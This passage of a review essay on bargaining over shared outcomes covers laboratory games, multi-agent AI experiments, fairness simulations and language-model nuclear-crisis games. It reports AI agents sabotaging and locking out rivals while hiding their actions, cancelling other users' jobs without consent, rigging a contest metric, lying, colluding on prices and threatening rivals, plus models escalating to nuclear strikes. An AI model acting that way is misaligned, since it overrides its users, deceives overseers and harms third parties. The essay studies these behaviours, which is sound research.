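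One version of the game let any team offer any other team any sum in return for a production target. The other let only teams that wanted less make offers, choosing from two sums and two targets. In groups of six, this second version pooled the payments and split them between the two free-drivers (the teams that wanted more) if both complied. All offers were binding.

| | No payments | Free choice of offer | Fixed menu |
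|---|---|---|---|
| Average level in pairs (efficient: 3.3) | 8.3 | 8.0 | 6.3 |
| Average level in sixes (efficient: 6) | 9.8 | 9.5 | 8.2 |
| Share of maximum earnings in sixes | 82% | 85% | 88% |
| Rounds with a payment, pairs | n/a | 29% | 48% |
| Rounds with a payment, sixes | n/a | 68% | 28% |

In theory, every pair should have reached its efficient level. Teams made plenty of offers, but when they could choose the terms, only 28 percent of their offers in pairs would have left the free-driver better off, compared with 79 percent with the menu. Free-drivers also turned down some profitable offers, accepting 11 of 19 when teams chose the terms and 66 of 81 with the menu.

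In groups of six with free choice, most rounds included a payment, but the common level hardly changed. Those who paid often failed to coordinate. In 36 percent of cases with at least two offers to free-drivers, all the offers went to the same one, so the other could make up the difference. With the menu, players made fewer payments, but these were more useful. Inequality did not change significantly in either version.

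Ghidoni and colleagues looked for simpler explanations in the teams' chat. Few messages showed confusion, and few concerned fairness or spite. About a third of the discussion of offers was about how useless the offers were. Low stakes do not seem to explain the failure either, since the pairs with the most to gain were no better at making mutually beneficial offers.

The failure may have more to do with the lack of communication. The *Coase theorem* predicts that parties who can bargain easily and with full information will reach an efficient result. According to Ghidoni and colleagues, most experiments on it let people talk freely, and those people typically succeed. Earlier experiments without free conversation had disappointing results, as this one did. The study is therefore weak evidence about governments that negotiate for years, or about AI agents that can exchange messages with almost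 no effort. It is better evidence that letting parties make payments is not enough when they have to find the right price and partners without talking.

### From students to states and machines

The main strength of these games is that researchers can change one rule and compare the results. Nobody could observe the same group of countries with and without the ability to push back. The players also earned real money, but not much. For a Bologna team that wanted 2, a common level of 6 was worth 20 cents more a round than a level of 10. A government facing a failed harvest might bargain or fight much harder.

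The researchers also invented the preferences and told everyone what they were, so the games can't show how far real parties disagree or whether they would lie about what they want. Like the free-driver model, the games leave out sanctions and force.

Many of these limits are common in the field. *How well do economic games model collective climate action?* (Martin, Timmons and Lunn, 2026) reviewed 165 studies. Of these, 92 used only students, 17 let players communicate, and only 21 recruited from groups of particular interest, such as climate policymakers. Two of the studies compared choices in a game with donations towards carbon credits, and found that cooperation in the game may be a poor predictor of donations.

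The wasted effort in the push-back games follows from the payoffs, so it should also occur between well-informed AI systems that each serve only their own side. The swings occurred because players could not predict each other. AI systems that showed each other their plans might avoid the swings, but systems that learned separately by trial and error might not. In Bologna, perfect prediction would have raised a group's earnings from 34 to 67 percent of the maximum, still less than the 75 percent it would have earned by doing nothing.

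The players in these games kept what they earned, whereas states and AI systems act on behalf of others. Heyen and Tavoni (2024), in *Strategic dimensions of solar geoengineering*, review experiments in which delegates contribute to a common good for a group, and the results conflict. In one, groups with elected leaders contributed more than people who decided for themselves. In another, representatives gave less than average, possibly to make other groups give more. In a third, delegates under pressure from two teammates gave more weight to the less cooperative of their suggestions. In all of these games, everybody wanted more of the good. Heyen and Tavoni know of no experiment that has put delegates into a good-or-bad game, which would be closer to the position of an AI system acting for a government.

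## Tests of AI agents with incompatible instructions

Two studies from the second half of 2026 tested AI agents that worked for different users and had to find out about each other during the task. In the laboratory games, by contrast, people acted for themselves and knew what everyone else wanted. Both studies are direct evidence about AI, although the disputes concerned software, schedules and dinner orders. The first study gave agents instructions that no single outcome could satisfy. In the second, users mostly competed for a limited resource, and a reasonable compromise was usually available.

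### One program, three languages

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes the first experiment. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put three copies of one model on separate virtual machines (simulated computers). A fourth machine ran the server side of an application written in Python. Each copy had to convert that software to a different language (Rust, Go or TypeScript), and none knew at first that the others existed. Researchers watched for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times with each model.

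The language of the live software is a shared outcome, since everyone who relies on the service gets the same version. Unlike a temperature or a release schedule, it has no intermediate settings, so at least two of the three principals will not get what they asked for under any settlement that keeps one version running.

All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They protected their own work and sabotaged each other's more and more aggressively. They blocked each other's access, shut down each other's programs and disguised what they were doing.

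The assumption of hostility was wrong but understandable, because an agent whose changes keep disappearing cannot tell from that alone whether it faces an attacker or a colleague with different instructions. Unlike in the clash model, part of this conflict came from a factual mistake, and some agents stopped escalating once they recognised that the others had conflicting orders. Repeating the test with agents that know about each other from the start would show how much of the fighting came from surprise.

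The agents could also shut a rival out completely, so the experiment is closer to the fights in bargaining theory than to the clash.

### How the runs ended

Anthropic sorted the runs into four groups by outcome. A run ended by force if one agent shut the others out, and by passivity if all but one gave up. It ended in a truce if all three agreed on a resolution, such as standing down. The remaining runs never settled.

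About 118 of the 120 runs with Mythos 5 (98 percent) ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not settle, and each model had dozens of runs still unresolved after four hours. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

In many of the truces, the agents left written apologies in the shared project, removed their harmful code, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a human to step in. This is probably the best an agent can do in that position, because only the users can say which of them should give way.

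### Whether more capable models fight less

The truce figure records only how a run ended, so it is weak evidence that the problem will shrink as models improve. In some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, one agent first won by force, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. Anthropic writes that Mythos models often lock the others out before resolving the conflict productively, and that models better at carrying out tasks can take forceful action sooner. An agent can restore a rival's access with little loss, but some actions in other conflicts cannot be undone in time. For example, a state that releases its reservoir in winter cannot recover the water by summer.

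Anthropic suspects that making peace depends on two things besides technical skill. One is whether a model considers what the other agents are trying to do and how they will react. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which behaved worst, repeatedly failed to do this. The other is whether a model stops and hands the decision to a human when it should, which conflicts with the independence that makes an agent useful for long tasks.

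Training may matter as much as capability. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson's essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes Claude's behaviour in Vending Bench Arena, a test in which AI agents compete in business. Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents. It removed that training for Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared. Training could also explain some of the difference between Opus 4.6 and later models in the language experiment, and if so, different training could reverse it.

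Anderson thinks the agents in the language experiment pursued their goals too eagerly, and warns that more aggressive reinforcement learning could let subtler mistakes lead to surprising conflicts. Outsiders would struggle to notice such a change. Developers publish a "system card" with test results for each new model, but Anderson finds that these cards include almost no tests with several agents.

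### A contest that favoured its proposer

In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents settled the dispute with a contest over how well the application performed in each language, and the losers handed over the software. In one run, the agent working on Rust looked for a measure that would seem neutral enough for the others to accept. It expected Rust to win and described the idea as self-serving but principled. In its written reasoning, it reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping", which means choosing a measure for the result it gives. The agents working on Go and TypeScript accepted the contest, lost, and gave up on what their users had asked for.

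Performance is a relevant measure, because all three users presumably wanted software that runs well. But someone may choose TypeScript because their colleagues already know it, which a speed test doesn't measure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each user cares only about getting the language they requested. If the agents fight, with equal chances of winning and a 40 percent chance of wrecking the service for everyone, each user has a 20 percent chance of success. Drawing lots would give each user a 33 percent chance. A speed contest that Rust wins 80 percent of the time would leave the other two users with 10 percent each, so they would be better off if their agents kept fighting.

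The other agents were copies of the same model, so they could probably have predicted the winner too. They may have given more weight to ending the dispute, or to an objective criterion, than to their instructions. In the theory of delegation games, this is a success of cooperation but a failure of control.

That failure is the main complaint in *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a critique on a personal website. It argues that rules the agents cannot rewrite should determine whether a user's task is complete, rather than the agents deciding among themselves. The 98 percent figure also counts truces whether or not the agents called in a human, so it overstates how often users had a say in the outcome.

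Another objection in the critique is that the researchers created the conflict and gave every agent full administrative control, two conditions that rarely occur together in normal use. The results therefore cannot show how often such fights happen in practice. This objection is fair, but the results are still evidence of how a fight develops. Anthropic says that behaviour in real use inspired the test, but describes no specific case.

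### One agent for everyone or one for each

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, October 2026) measured what users lose when each has a separate agent. The study covers 77 scenarios and five models: Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and Qwen3.8-max. The researchers compared a single agent, the coordinator, that received every user's request with teams in which each user had their own agent. They tested these teams with and without messages between agents.

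The table gives average results as a percentage of the best achievable. For the personal assistants, the percentage is the share of runs that honoured one particular user's request.

| Setting | What the users share | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal assistants | One order or booking | 88 | 44 | 75 | 37 |
| Overnight computing | A token budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
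| Software release | Time on test machines | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | A full calendar | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

The coordinator did better than the team in every row. In three of the four rows, Opus 5 was a better coordinator than Sonnet 5 and also had a wider gap between coordinator and team. Opus 5's teams mostly beat Sonnet 5's, so more capable agents did achieve more, but separating them still lowered results by about as much as it did for Sonnet 5, or more.

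Only the personal assistants had to produce one result for everybody. The other three settings concern the division of something scarce.

### Shaping one order

The personal assistants worked for groups of 4, 8 or 16 people who wanted a joint food delivery, restaurant reservation or trip. In one scenario, four colleagues have $92 to spend at one restaurant. One of them, Darius, has coeliac disease and has asked the team in a note not to spend its budget on certified gluten-free dishes for him, since two plain side dishes will do. An order that follows his request costs $91.90. Only the agent that opened the order can submit it, so one party's agent has the final say.

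Darius's request leaves more money for his colleagues. Another user offers to pay more than an even share of a booking so that others can pay less. When a team ignores such a request, a conflict of interest is very unlikely to be the cause. Some requests are closer to a disagreement about a setting. For example, a request to eat early because of a medication schedule affects the whole group, because a group reservation has one time. Nine of the 25 scenarios involved safety in this way, and coordinators did better in those too.

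Most of the problems came from timing. In at least 94 percent of the team runs that produced an order or booking, the submitting agent was sent the request. But that agent had the request in its working context when it submitted in only 47 to 67 percent of these runs, depending on the model. Agents honoured the request 56 to 68 percent of the time when it was in context and 19 to 36 percent of the time when it was not.

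Agents also undid each other's work. In 65 to 77 percent of runs, at least one edit went against the request, for example by removing an item the user wanted. One run with Sonnet 5 contained 519 such edits. In more than half of the runs with Claude models, an agent made a claim about a person that was unsupported by any information it had. Paliskara and colleagues used an AI judge to find these claims and did not check its results against human judgment.

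To test remedies, they reran team runs that had failed and counted how many now kept the request:

| Change | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead agent may submit | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| Agent must read all its messages before submitting | 73.1% | 62.3% |
| Same, plus notes on each order and approval by each user's agent | 78.9% | 72.0% |

The first row shows how much depended on chance. Compared with that, forced reading added 28 points for Opus 5 and 32 for Sonnet 5. Giving one lead agent sole power to submit made almost no difference, probably because a lead can submit too early as easily as any other agent.

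In a separate set of runs, the agents worked under written house rules, including one against changing another person's items without the consent of that person's agent. The share of requests honoured rose from 44 to 58 percent for Opus 5 and from 37 to 61 percent for Sonnet 5, still well below the coordinators' share. The agents often broke the consent rule despite knowing it, and over 90 percent of the edits that spoiled another user's items still came before that user's agent had sent any message.

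### Dividing a budget

In the overnight computing scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers each left an agent with jobs to run on a shared budget too small for all of them. In one scenario, the jobs needed 288 million tokens and the budget was 100 million. One researcher needed 72 million for evidence that executives would review on Monday. Another needed 90 million for an experiment that had no date yet, and wrote that Friday would be fine. A sensible plan funds the first and postpones the second, but a team has to agree on who will wait.

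Teams seldom reached such a plan. Without messages, they achieved only 7 percent of the optimum with Opus 5 and 2 percent with Sonnet 5. Messages raised this to 30 and 12 percent, still less than half of what the coordinators achieved. These losses look more like neglect than conflict, since many agents did nothing and teams used tokens on jobs that never finished. As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent for Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 percent for GPT-5.6-sol, one of the two GPT models.

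Some agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent. GPT and Qwen agents did so between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times on average, and Opus 5 never did. Yet runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a high total score can hide the fact that an agent cancelled another user's work.

Paliskara and colleagues then added a team lead with no jobs of its own. In some versions only the lead could change jobs, and in others it only gave advice. Every version did better than the leaderless team at every team size, by 13 to 57 points. In teams of four and eight, leads that ranked jobs strictly by value even beat the coordinator.

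That comparison isn't quite even, because every lead was told to spend the budget where it would do the most good and not to aim for equal shares, while the coordinator only had to do its best for everyone. Adding a lead therefore meant adding both a rule for comparing the users' claims and someone to apply it. In the theory of joint ownership, that rule is the set of weights the owners have to agree on.

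The software-release scenarios help to separate the effect of a priority rule from the effect of having a lead. Four users each wanted a change included before a deadline, but there was too little time to test all four. Coordinators almost always took the changes in order of value, while teams followed that order for only 19 to 49 percent of pairs. When the agents knew the release manager's priorities and a lead dropped the least important change, teams of both models reached 97 percent of the best possible value. Without a lead, Opus 5 agents that knew the priorities did about as well, as did Sonnet 5 agents that were also instructed to drop the last change. These tests had only five runs per scenario, but they suggest that most of the improvement came from an agreed order of priorities.

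Anthropic found less benefit from hierarchy when groups of 10 to 80 agents built a computer game together. Naming one agent "CEO" and telling the rest to take assignments from it made little difference. According to *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?*, the CEO had no real control. That may partly explain the result, but the advisory leads in the computing scenarios helped even though they had no special tools either. Ranking jobs by value, as a lead can do, is a more clearly defined task than designing a good game.

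In the clinic test, agents had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar by moving routine appointments. For four of the five models, teams that could not exchange messages did at least as well as teams that could, probably because the agents could already see a shared calendar and patient notes. Clearer procedures helped much more. When agents were told to book urgent patients that day, act on information from other callers and finish a booking before ending the call, success rose from about 71 to 95 percent for Opus 5 and from 65 to 92 percent for Sonnet 5. Both teams overtook their coordinators, which did not receive these instructions. Separate agents can therefore work well when everyone accepts the same procedure, which is easier to arrange in a clinic than between governments.

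### From office tasks to states

Nobody seems to have replicated either study yet. Cost may be one reason. Paliskara and colleagues plan to release 74 of their scenarios as a benchmark called MAMUBench, and a team of Opus 5 agents processes about 3.4 billion tokens in running each of them once. A replication could correct for some choices that may favour the coordinator. For instance, the researchers screened the clinic scenarios during development to make sure a Sonnet 5 coordinator could succeed 80 percent of the time.

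Agents in these tests usually worked with copies of themselves, whereas rival states would probably use different models. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that act across organisations, warns that agents built on the same model share blind spots and errors. In the language experiment, all three copies could misread each other in the same way. But similarity may also have helped them make peace, since copies of one model probably apply similar standards for a fair contest. Agents trained on different standards of fairness might not accept each other's proposals.

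The coordinators' task was also easier because users described their needs honestly, as when the researcher who could wait until Friday said so. But a government bargaining over water has a reason to call every request urgent, and it may refuse to share sensitive information with a common system if it distrusts its neighbour.

Separate agents may not be honest when acting for their users either. In *Trilemma* (November 2026), personal agents negotiated for users with competing private preferences. In one example, two data scientists had to take different tasks, and both privately refused to work with a third colleague. The agents deceived each other without being told to. How much they disclosed depended strongly on whether they were told to keep information confidential.

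In the office settings, a platform provider could impose a rule such as forced reading. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) proposes that such a provider could limit how much each agent takes if the agents of wealthy users keep monopolising a scarce resource. States that share a river have no provider above them, so they would have to agree first on the rule and then on who enforces it.

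Training agents to avoid conflict could encourage them to collude at the expense of others. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents sold the same product, each with instructions to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no direct channel, they still matched prices through a public list. The sellers avoided a price war, but at their customers' expense. Two states' systems could likewise settle on a schedule for releasing water that suits both states but floods a third country. Anderson describes this danger more generally as a tension between avoiding conflict and avoiding collusion.

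None of the users in either study could retaliate. They gave their instructions and left, and in the assistant scenarios many told their agents not to wait for them. The prospect of sanctions or a counter-attack might have deterred some of the lockouts in the language experiment, or made the fight worse. Truces would also be harder to keep, because a government could overrule a system that gave away the summer water after losing a contest. A truce would last only if the governments had agreed beforehand to accept the result.

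## Simulated bargaining between learning agents and between model-run states

If rival governments train AI systems separately, the systems may learn different standards of fairness. Researchers have studied this problem in simulations, first with small learning agents and later with language models. All the players in these simulations are AI systems, but only some of the games involve a shared outcome.

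### Two fair rules and no agreement

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) considers two parties, A and B, who each train a system to act for them and deploy it without consulting the other. The systems then play a game with two options. If both choose the first, A gets 4 and B gets 1. If both choose the second, each party gets 2. If they choose differently, neither party gets anything. Both matching outcomes are Pareto-optimal Nash equilibria.

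Suppose each party sincerely wants its system to be fair. A system that maximises the total payoff will choose the first option, while one that protects whoever is worse off will choose the second. If the two meet, both parties get zero, although each built its system to cooperate. This is an example of *normative disagreement*, in which parties disagree about which fairness rule should select among mutually beneficial agreements. Under a third respectable rule, which maximises the product of the two payoffs, the systems would toss a coin between the options.

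| Agreement | A gets | B gets | Total | Lower payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First option | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Second option | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Coin toss (on average) | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

Fairness rules still exclude some demands. If the two ways of matching gave the parties payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11), the second would fail every impartial rule. If the payoffs were (3, 2) and (2, 3), a coin toss would satisfy every impartial rule. The difficulty arises when the parties' positions differ, as they do for an upstream and a downstream state.

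The game involves a shared choice, but it exaggerates the harm of failing to agree. There will still be a temperature if two states can't agree on one, but these players get nothing without an agreement. That should make agreement easier, yet even well-meaning agents can fail to reach one. In the bargaining theory of war, incompatible demands of this kind are one reason rational parties fight.

Stastny and colleagues trained agents with two learning methods that usually produce cooperation. In the first, an agent accounts for how its behaviour will change what the other learns. In the second, a form of tit-for-tat, an agent follows the plan that is best by its own fairness rule and punishes a partner who departs from it. Agents trained separately usually cooperated in games with a single cooperative outcome, such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In games like the one above, separately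 trained agents did slightly worse than agents trained together if they followed the same fairness rule, and much worse if they followed different ones.

In one of these games, two agents collect coins on a grid. They can take some coins only together, which gives the highest total but favours one of them. The other coins go to a single agent. A rule that counts inequality as well as the total lets the less favoured agent take some of these for itself. The scores below are for tit-for-tat agents, on a scale from 0 (complete failure) to 1 (the best result under either rule).

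| First agent's rule | Second agent: highest total | Second agent: less inequality | Second agent: accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Less inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accepts either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Two agents with different fairness rules almost completely failed when the less favoured agent cared about inequality and its partner cared only about the total, but they did well when the rules were swapped. This is probably because a less favoured agent that cares about inequality takes extra coins, which its partner treats as cheating and punishes. If it cares only about the total, it takes no extra coins, so its partner has nothing to punish. A difference in fairness rules therefore causes trouble mainly when one agent claims something that the other's rule doesn't allow.

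Stastny and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, two agents that are each optimal by their own rule can end up punishing each other for the rest of the game.

### Agents that can change their rule

The proposed remedy is to give an agent a list of acceptable rules. When the agent sees its partner following another rule on the list, it picks again at random. It punishes only real defection. In the simple game, two agents that accept both rules have an even chance of matching in each round, so the chance that they still mismatch after five rounds is about 3 percent. In the experiments with this game, coordination failed only when the two lists had no rule in common. In the coin game, making one agent flexible raised the score of the worst pair from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent was made flexible.

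Flexibility has a price, because a flexible agent that meets a rigid one always ends up following the rigid agent's rule. Suppose each party must decide in advance whether its agent will accept both rules or only the one that suits that party. Ignoring the few rounds that flexible agents lose before they match, the average payoffs in the simple game are:

| | B's agent is flexible | B's agent is rigid |
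|---|---|---|
| A's agent is flexible | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| A's agent is rigid | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each party wants to be rigid if the other is flexible, and vice versa. This gives two equilibria without chance, and each party prefers a different one, so they face the original problem again when choosing whether to be rigid or flexible. In a third equilibrium, each party independently chooses to be rigid a third of the time, so in one case out of nine both are rigid and get nothing. Stastny and colleagues show a general trade-off in which, beyond a certain point, an agent can do better against partners that follow other rules only by becoming exploitable.

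The agents in Stastny and colleagues' experiments knew each other's payoffs exactly, and the researchers wrote the list of rules by hand. Real parties could hide what an agreement is worth to them, or pretend to believe in whichever rule favours them. The researchers suggested training agents to discuss which principles to use, and language models can at least attempt this.

### Language models that can talk it over

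Several studies have had language models play the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players want to choose the same option but prefer different ones. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), all the models gradually coordinated better over repeated rounds, which suggests that practice helps. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) found that messages consistently improved cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but that coordination in the Battle of the Sexes was generally lower with messages than without. The Battle of the Sexes result comes from a reduced number of runs, but it is plausible because messages let each player argue for its favourite as well as propose a compromise.

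*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) comes closer to normative disagreement. Its agents drew on philosophical texts defending opposing ethical theories, then negotiated an allocation that could not satisfy all the theories. The paper concludes that aligning the agents does not guarantee a fair result. However, its agents were dividing resources, so each could have its own portion.

A shared idea of fairness can also lead agents to a poor outcome. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of agents needed common resources for different projects. They asked for equal amounts in 12.5 percent of rounds, and in nearly half of those rounds another division would have been better for them jointly. They could have found it by asking what each project required. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) reports a similar result for models acting as buyers and sellers. The models reached agreements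 easily, but even the two with the highest quoted rates of efficient and fair deals made such deals only about 8 percent of the time.

Language models may also be too flexible. In a trading game described in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), they accepted most offers, while people made strategic concessions based on norms of fairness. An agent that accepts most offers will seldom end up with nothing, but a rigid opponent can take advantage of it.

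*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), the newest of these experiments, has a real shared outcome because one plan applies to three groups. A single model played all three groups' representatives, each told to earn as much as possible for its group. In each game, one representative asked for a plan, a second (the proposer) put one plan to a vote, and any of the three could veto it. After a veto, every group received a fallback payoff.

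Two of the four plans would have made everyone better off, and the representative who stood to lose always asked for such a plan. The proposer also had a reminder that it needed three votes. Yet in 60 games with Qwen3-Next-80B, the groups reached a mutually beneficial agreement only 6 times. They reached one 31 times when the proposer could see how many groups would gain under each plan, but choosing a plan at random would have done about as well. The voters did much better. They approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the group that stood to lose rejected each of the other 83.

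An earlier study by Ali, which used GPT-4.1, compared voting rules. A majority vote passed 15 of 24 offers, all at one group's expense. Requiring unanimity, which gave every group a veto, passed only two, both of which helped everyone. The veto therefore protected groups from plans that would have hurt them, but it usually left them with the fallback, much as a moratorium can leave two countries worse off than a joint setting would.

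### One crop for everyone

Agents can also settle on a shared outcome without messages or a rule of fairness. In *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020) put 24 learning agents in a landscape with 685 berry plants of five colours. Each agent earned a reward of 2 for eating a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. Berries ripened much faster when more plants had the same colour, so everyone could eat the most if all the plants were one colour. An agent could replant an unripe berry in another colour, which took time away from eating. It could also use a beam to remove a rival from the game temporarily.

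The agents disagree about a shared outcome, the mix of colours. But a mixture is the worst result for all of them, whereas a temperature halfway between two preferred settings is often a good compromise. The agents therefore had more reason to give way than states that disagree about the climate do.

When agents were split into four groups of six, with each group preferring a different colour, they replanted over each other's work, attacked each other more and ate less than agents with a common favourite. In a longer simulation, the groups had 11, 5, 4 and 4 members. Each group at first planted its own colour. Then the group that preferred blue started planting red, the largest group's favourite, and the group that preferred yellow later did the same. The agents also planted less and less overall, probably because they had learned to stop undoing each other's work. The convention favoured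 the largest group, although it had fewer than half of the agents.

Factors other than group size also mattered. When 8 agents faced 16, the smaller group could shift the landscape towards its own colour if that colour was worth far more to it than the other colours. Among four equal groups, the brightest colour tended to win because the agents' vision system responded to it more strongly, which shows that a convention can favour one side for reasons unrelated to anyone's interests.

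The starting point could matter even more. When agents with four different tastes began in an all-yellow landscape, they left it yellow. Agents that all preferred red also left it yellow, because no agent could gain by replanting alone. If AI systems learned to maintain a shared setting this way, it could persist even after every party wanted a different one.

Disagreement caused only some of the losses. Even when every agent had the same favourite colour, that colour's share of the landscape stopped growing at about 58 percent, because beyond that point each agent did better by eating and leaving the planting to others. The ability to attack also made agreement harder. The agents converged more fully on one colour when Köster and colleagues disabled the attack beam.

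These conventions formed over millions of steps of trial and error, but states in a dispute would get far less practice. The agents also failed to adapt when the mix of tastes changed from one round to the next. Learning doesn't always produce a convention. In *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), two simulated learners with no memory of earlier moves played the Battle of the Sexes. Each kept choosing the option it preferred, and both earned nothing.

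### Learning agents that negotiate over the climate

*AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (Zhang, Williams and colleagues, 2025) presents RICE-N, a simulation of the world's climate and economy in which each region is a learning agent. In each five-year step, the regions negotiate and then choose their climate and economic policies. The paper compares two negotiation procedures with a baseline of no negotiation. In one, regions negotiate in pairs. In the other, called Basic Club, regions that cut emissions form a club backed by border tariffs. Both procedures significantly reduced warming with a small loss of production, and spread the cost of cutting emissions more evenly.

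*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the club sustained itself in the versions tested, and that the two procedures led to materially different results from the same economy. Parties could therefore disagree over which procedure to use, as joint owners of a system could over which weights to use.

It is less clear why the club works. *AI4GCC* (2023), a critique of an early version of RICE-N, found that in most cases even the maximum tariffs made little or no difference to regions' rewards compared with no tariffs. If that is still true, fear of tariffs can't be what holds the club together. *AI4GCC-Team -- Below Sea Level* (2023), the competition entry that proposed Basic Club, suggests another explanation. In the competition, an agreement restricted the actions a region could take afterwards, so regions couldn't break their promises. They therefore had no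 commitment problem, unlike the three states on the Syr Darya, which all broke theirs.

In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation*, Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira (2026) simulated four identical agents that set climate policy every year from 2016 to 2085. Each year, the agents could offer one another commitments to reduce methane and accept or reject these offers, but they were free to break their commitments. An agent that fell short of a commitment received a penalty. The table gives the range over three runs at each penalty level, with medium damage from warming. Rewards are negative because they measure costs, so a number closer to zero is better. They exclude the penalties.

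| Penalty | Group's reward | Peak warming (°C) | Average commitment accepted (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −89.5 to −88.2 | 1.54 to 1.56 | n/a |
| Low | −85.9 to −85.1 | 1.47 to 1.48 | 0.11 to 0.68 |
| Medium | −85.6 to −85.3 | 1.47 | 0.19 to 0.83 |
| High | −88.5 to −85.7 | 1.47 to 1.48 | 0 to 0.32 |

Without penalties, the agents did worse than under a fixed plan of equal effort, which gives −87.1. They free-rode, because an agent that makes less effort than the others gains slightly at their expense. With a low penalty, the agents did better than the equal-effort plan, although they still broke between 5 and 15 of 69 commitments. A medium penalty ended the violations. With a high penalty, the agents avoided ambitious commitments, because they couldn't be punished for breaking promises they hadn't made.

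Moll-Elsborg and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between enforcement and participation. The case for some penalty is stronger than the case against a high one, because peak warming was about the same at all three penalty levels and three runs are very few. The researchers present the work as a way to test the design of agreements, not as a forecast of what countries will do.

Because the four agents are identical, they all want the same climate and disagree only about who should bear the burden of achieving it. The regions in RICE-N differ, but they also negotiate mainly over how to share the burden of emission cuts. These simulations are therefore better evidence about how to keep an agreement on a shared setting than about how to choose that setting. Testing how to choose it would require at least one region that preferred a warmer world.

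### Language models in nuclear crises

The simulations that have attracted the most attention do not involve a common level. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found the models significantly more aggressive. Both studies tested models that are now several generations old.

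In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran longer games in which Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. Every turn, both leaders assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the player whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

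| Model | Won, against other models | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of threatening strategic strikes | Reached full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 33% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column includes accidental escalation. GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war twice, but both times an accident had escalated a less extreme choice. Gemini made the only deliberate decision to start a full nuclear war.

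No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when losing badly. The mildest action they took was a return to the starting position, which made up about 7 percent of choices. Threats seldom worked. After one side took an action at the nuclear level, the other de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. In the clash model, the threat of push-back can lead a free-driver to accept a joint setting, but this assumes that the free-driver responds by calculating its losses. Payne's results are a reason to doubt that language models would do so reliably.

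Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. It lost all its games against other models without a deadline and won 75 percent of those with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of the games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne concludes that developers should test a model under different time limits before calling it safe. He acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed.

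The players fought over territory, alliances, resources or the survival of a regime. Every game had a winner, and 86 percent ended in a knockout. A player that expects somebody to win has little reason to concede, which may help explain the missing concessions. By contrast, states that want different river flows or temperatures can often both gain by agreeing on a value in between. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) includes arms-control scenarios, which are closer to bargaining over a common limit.

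The prompts also pushed the models towards boldness. Claude justified one escalation by noting that the scenario "explicitly states this opportunity may not come again". The instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, and Gemini, which Payne calls "the madman" for its erratic play, cited that description as part of its strategy. Language may matter too. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that all of Payne's games were in English, and asks whether the cultural associations of another language could make models more restrained.

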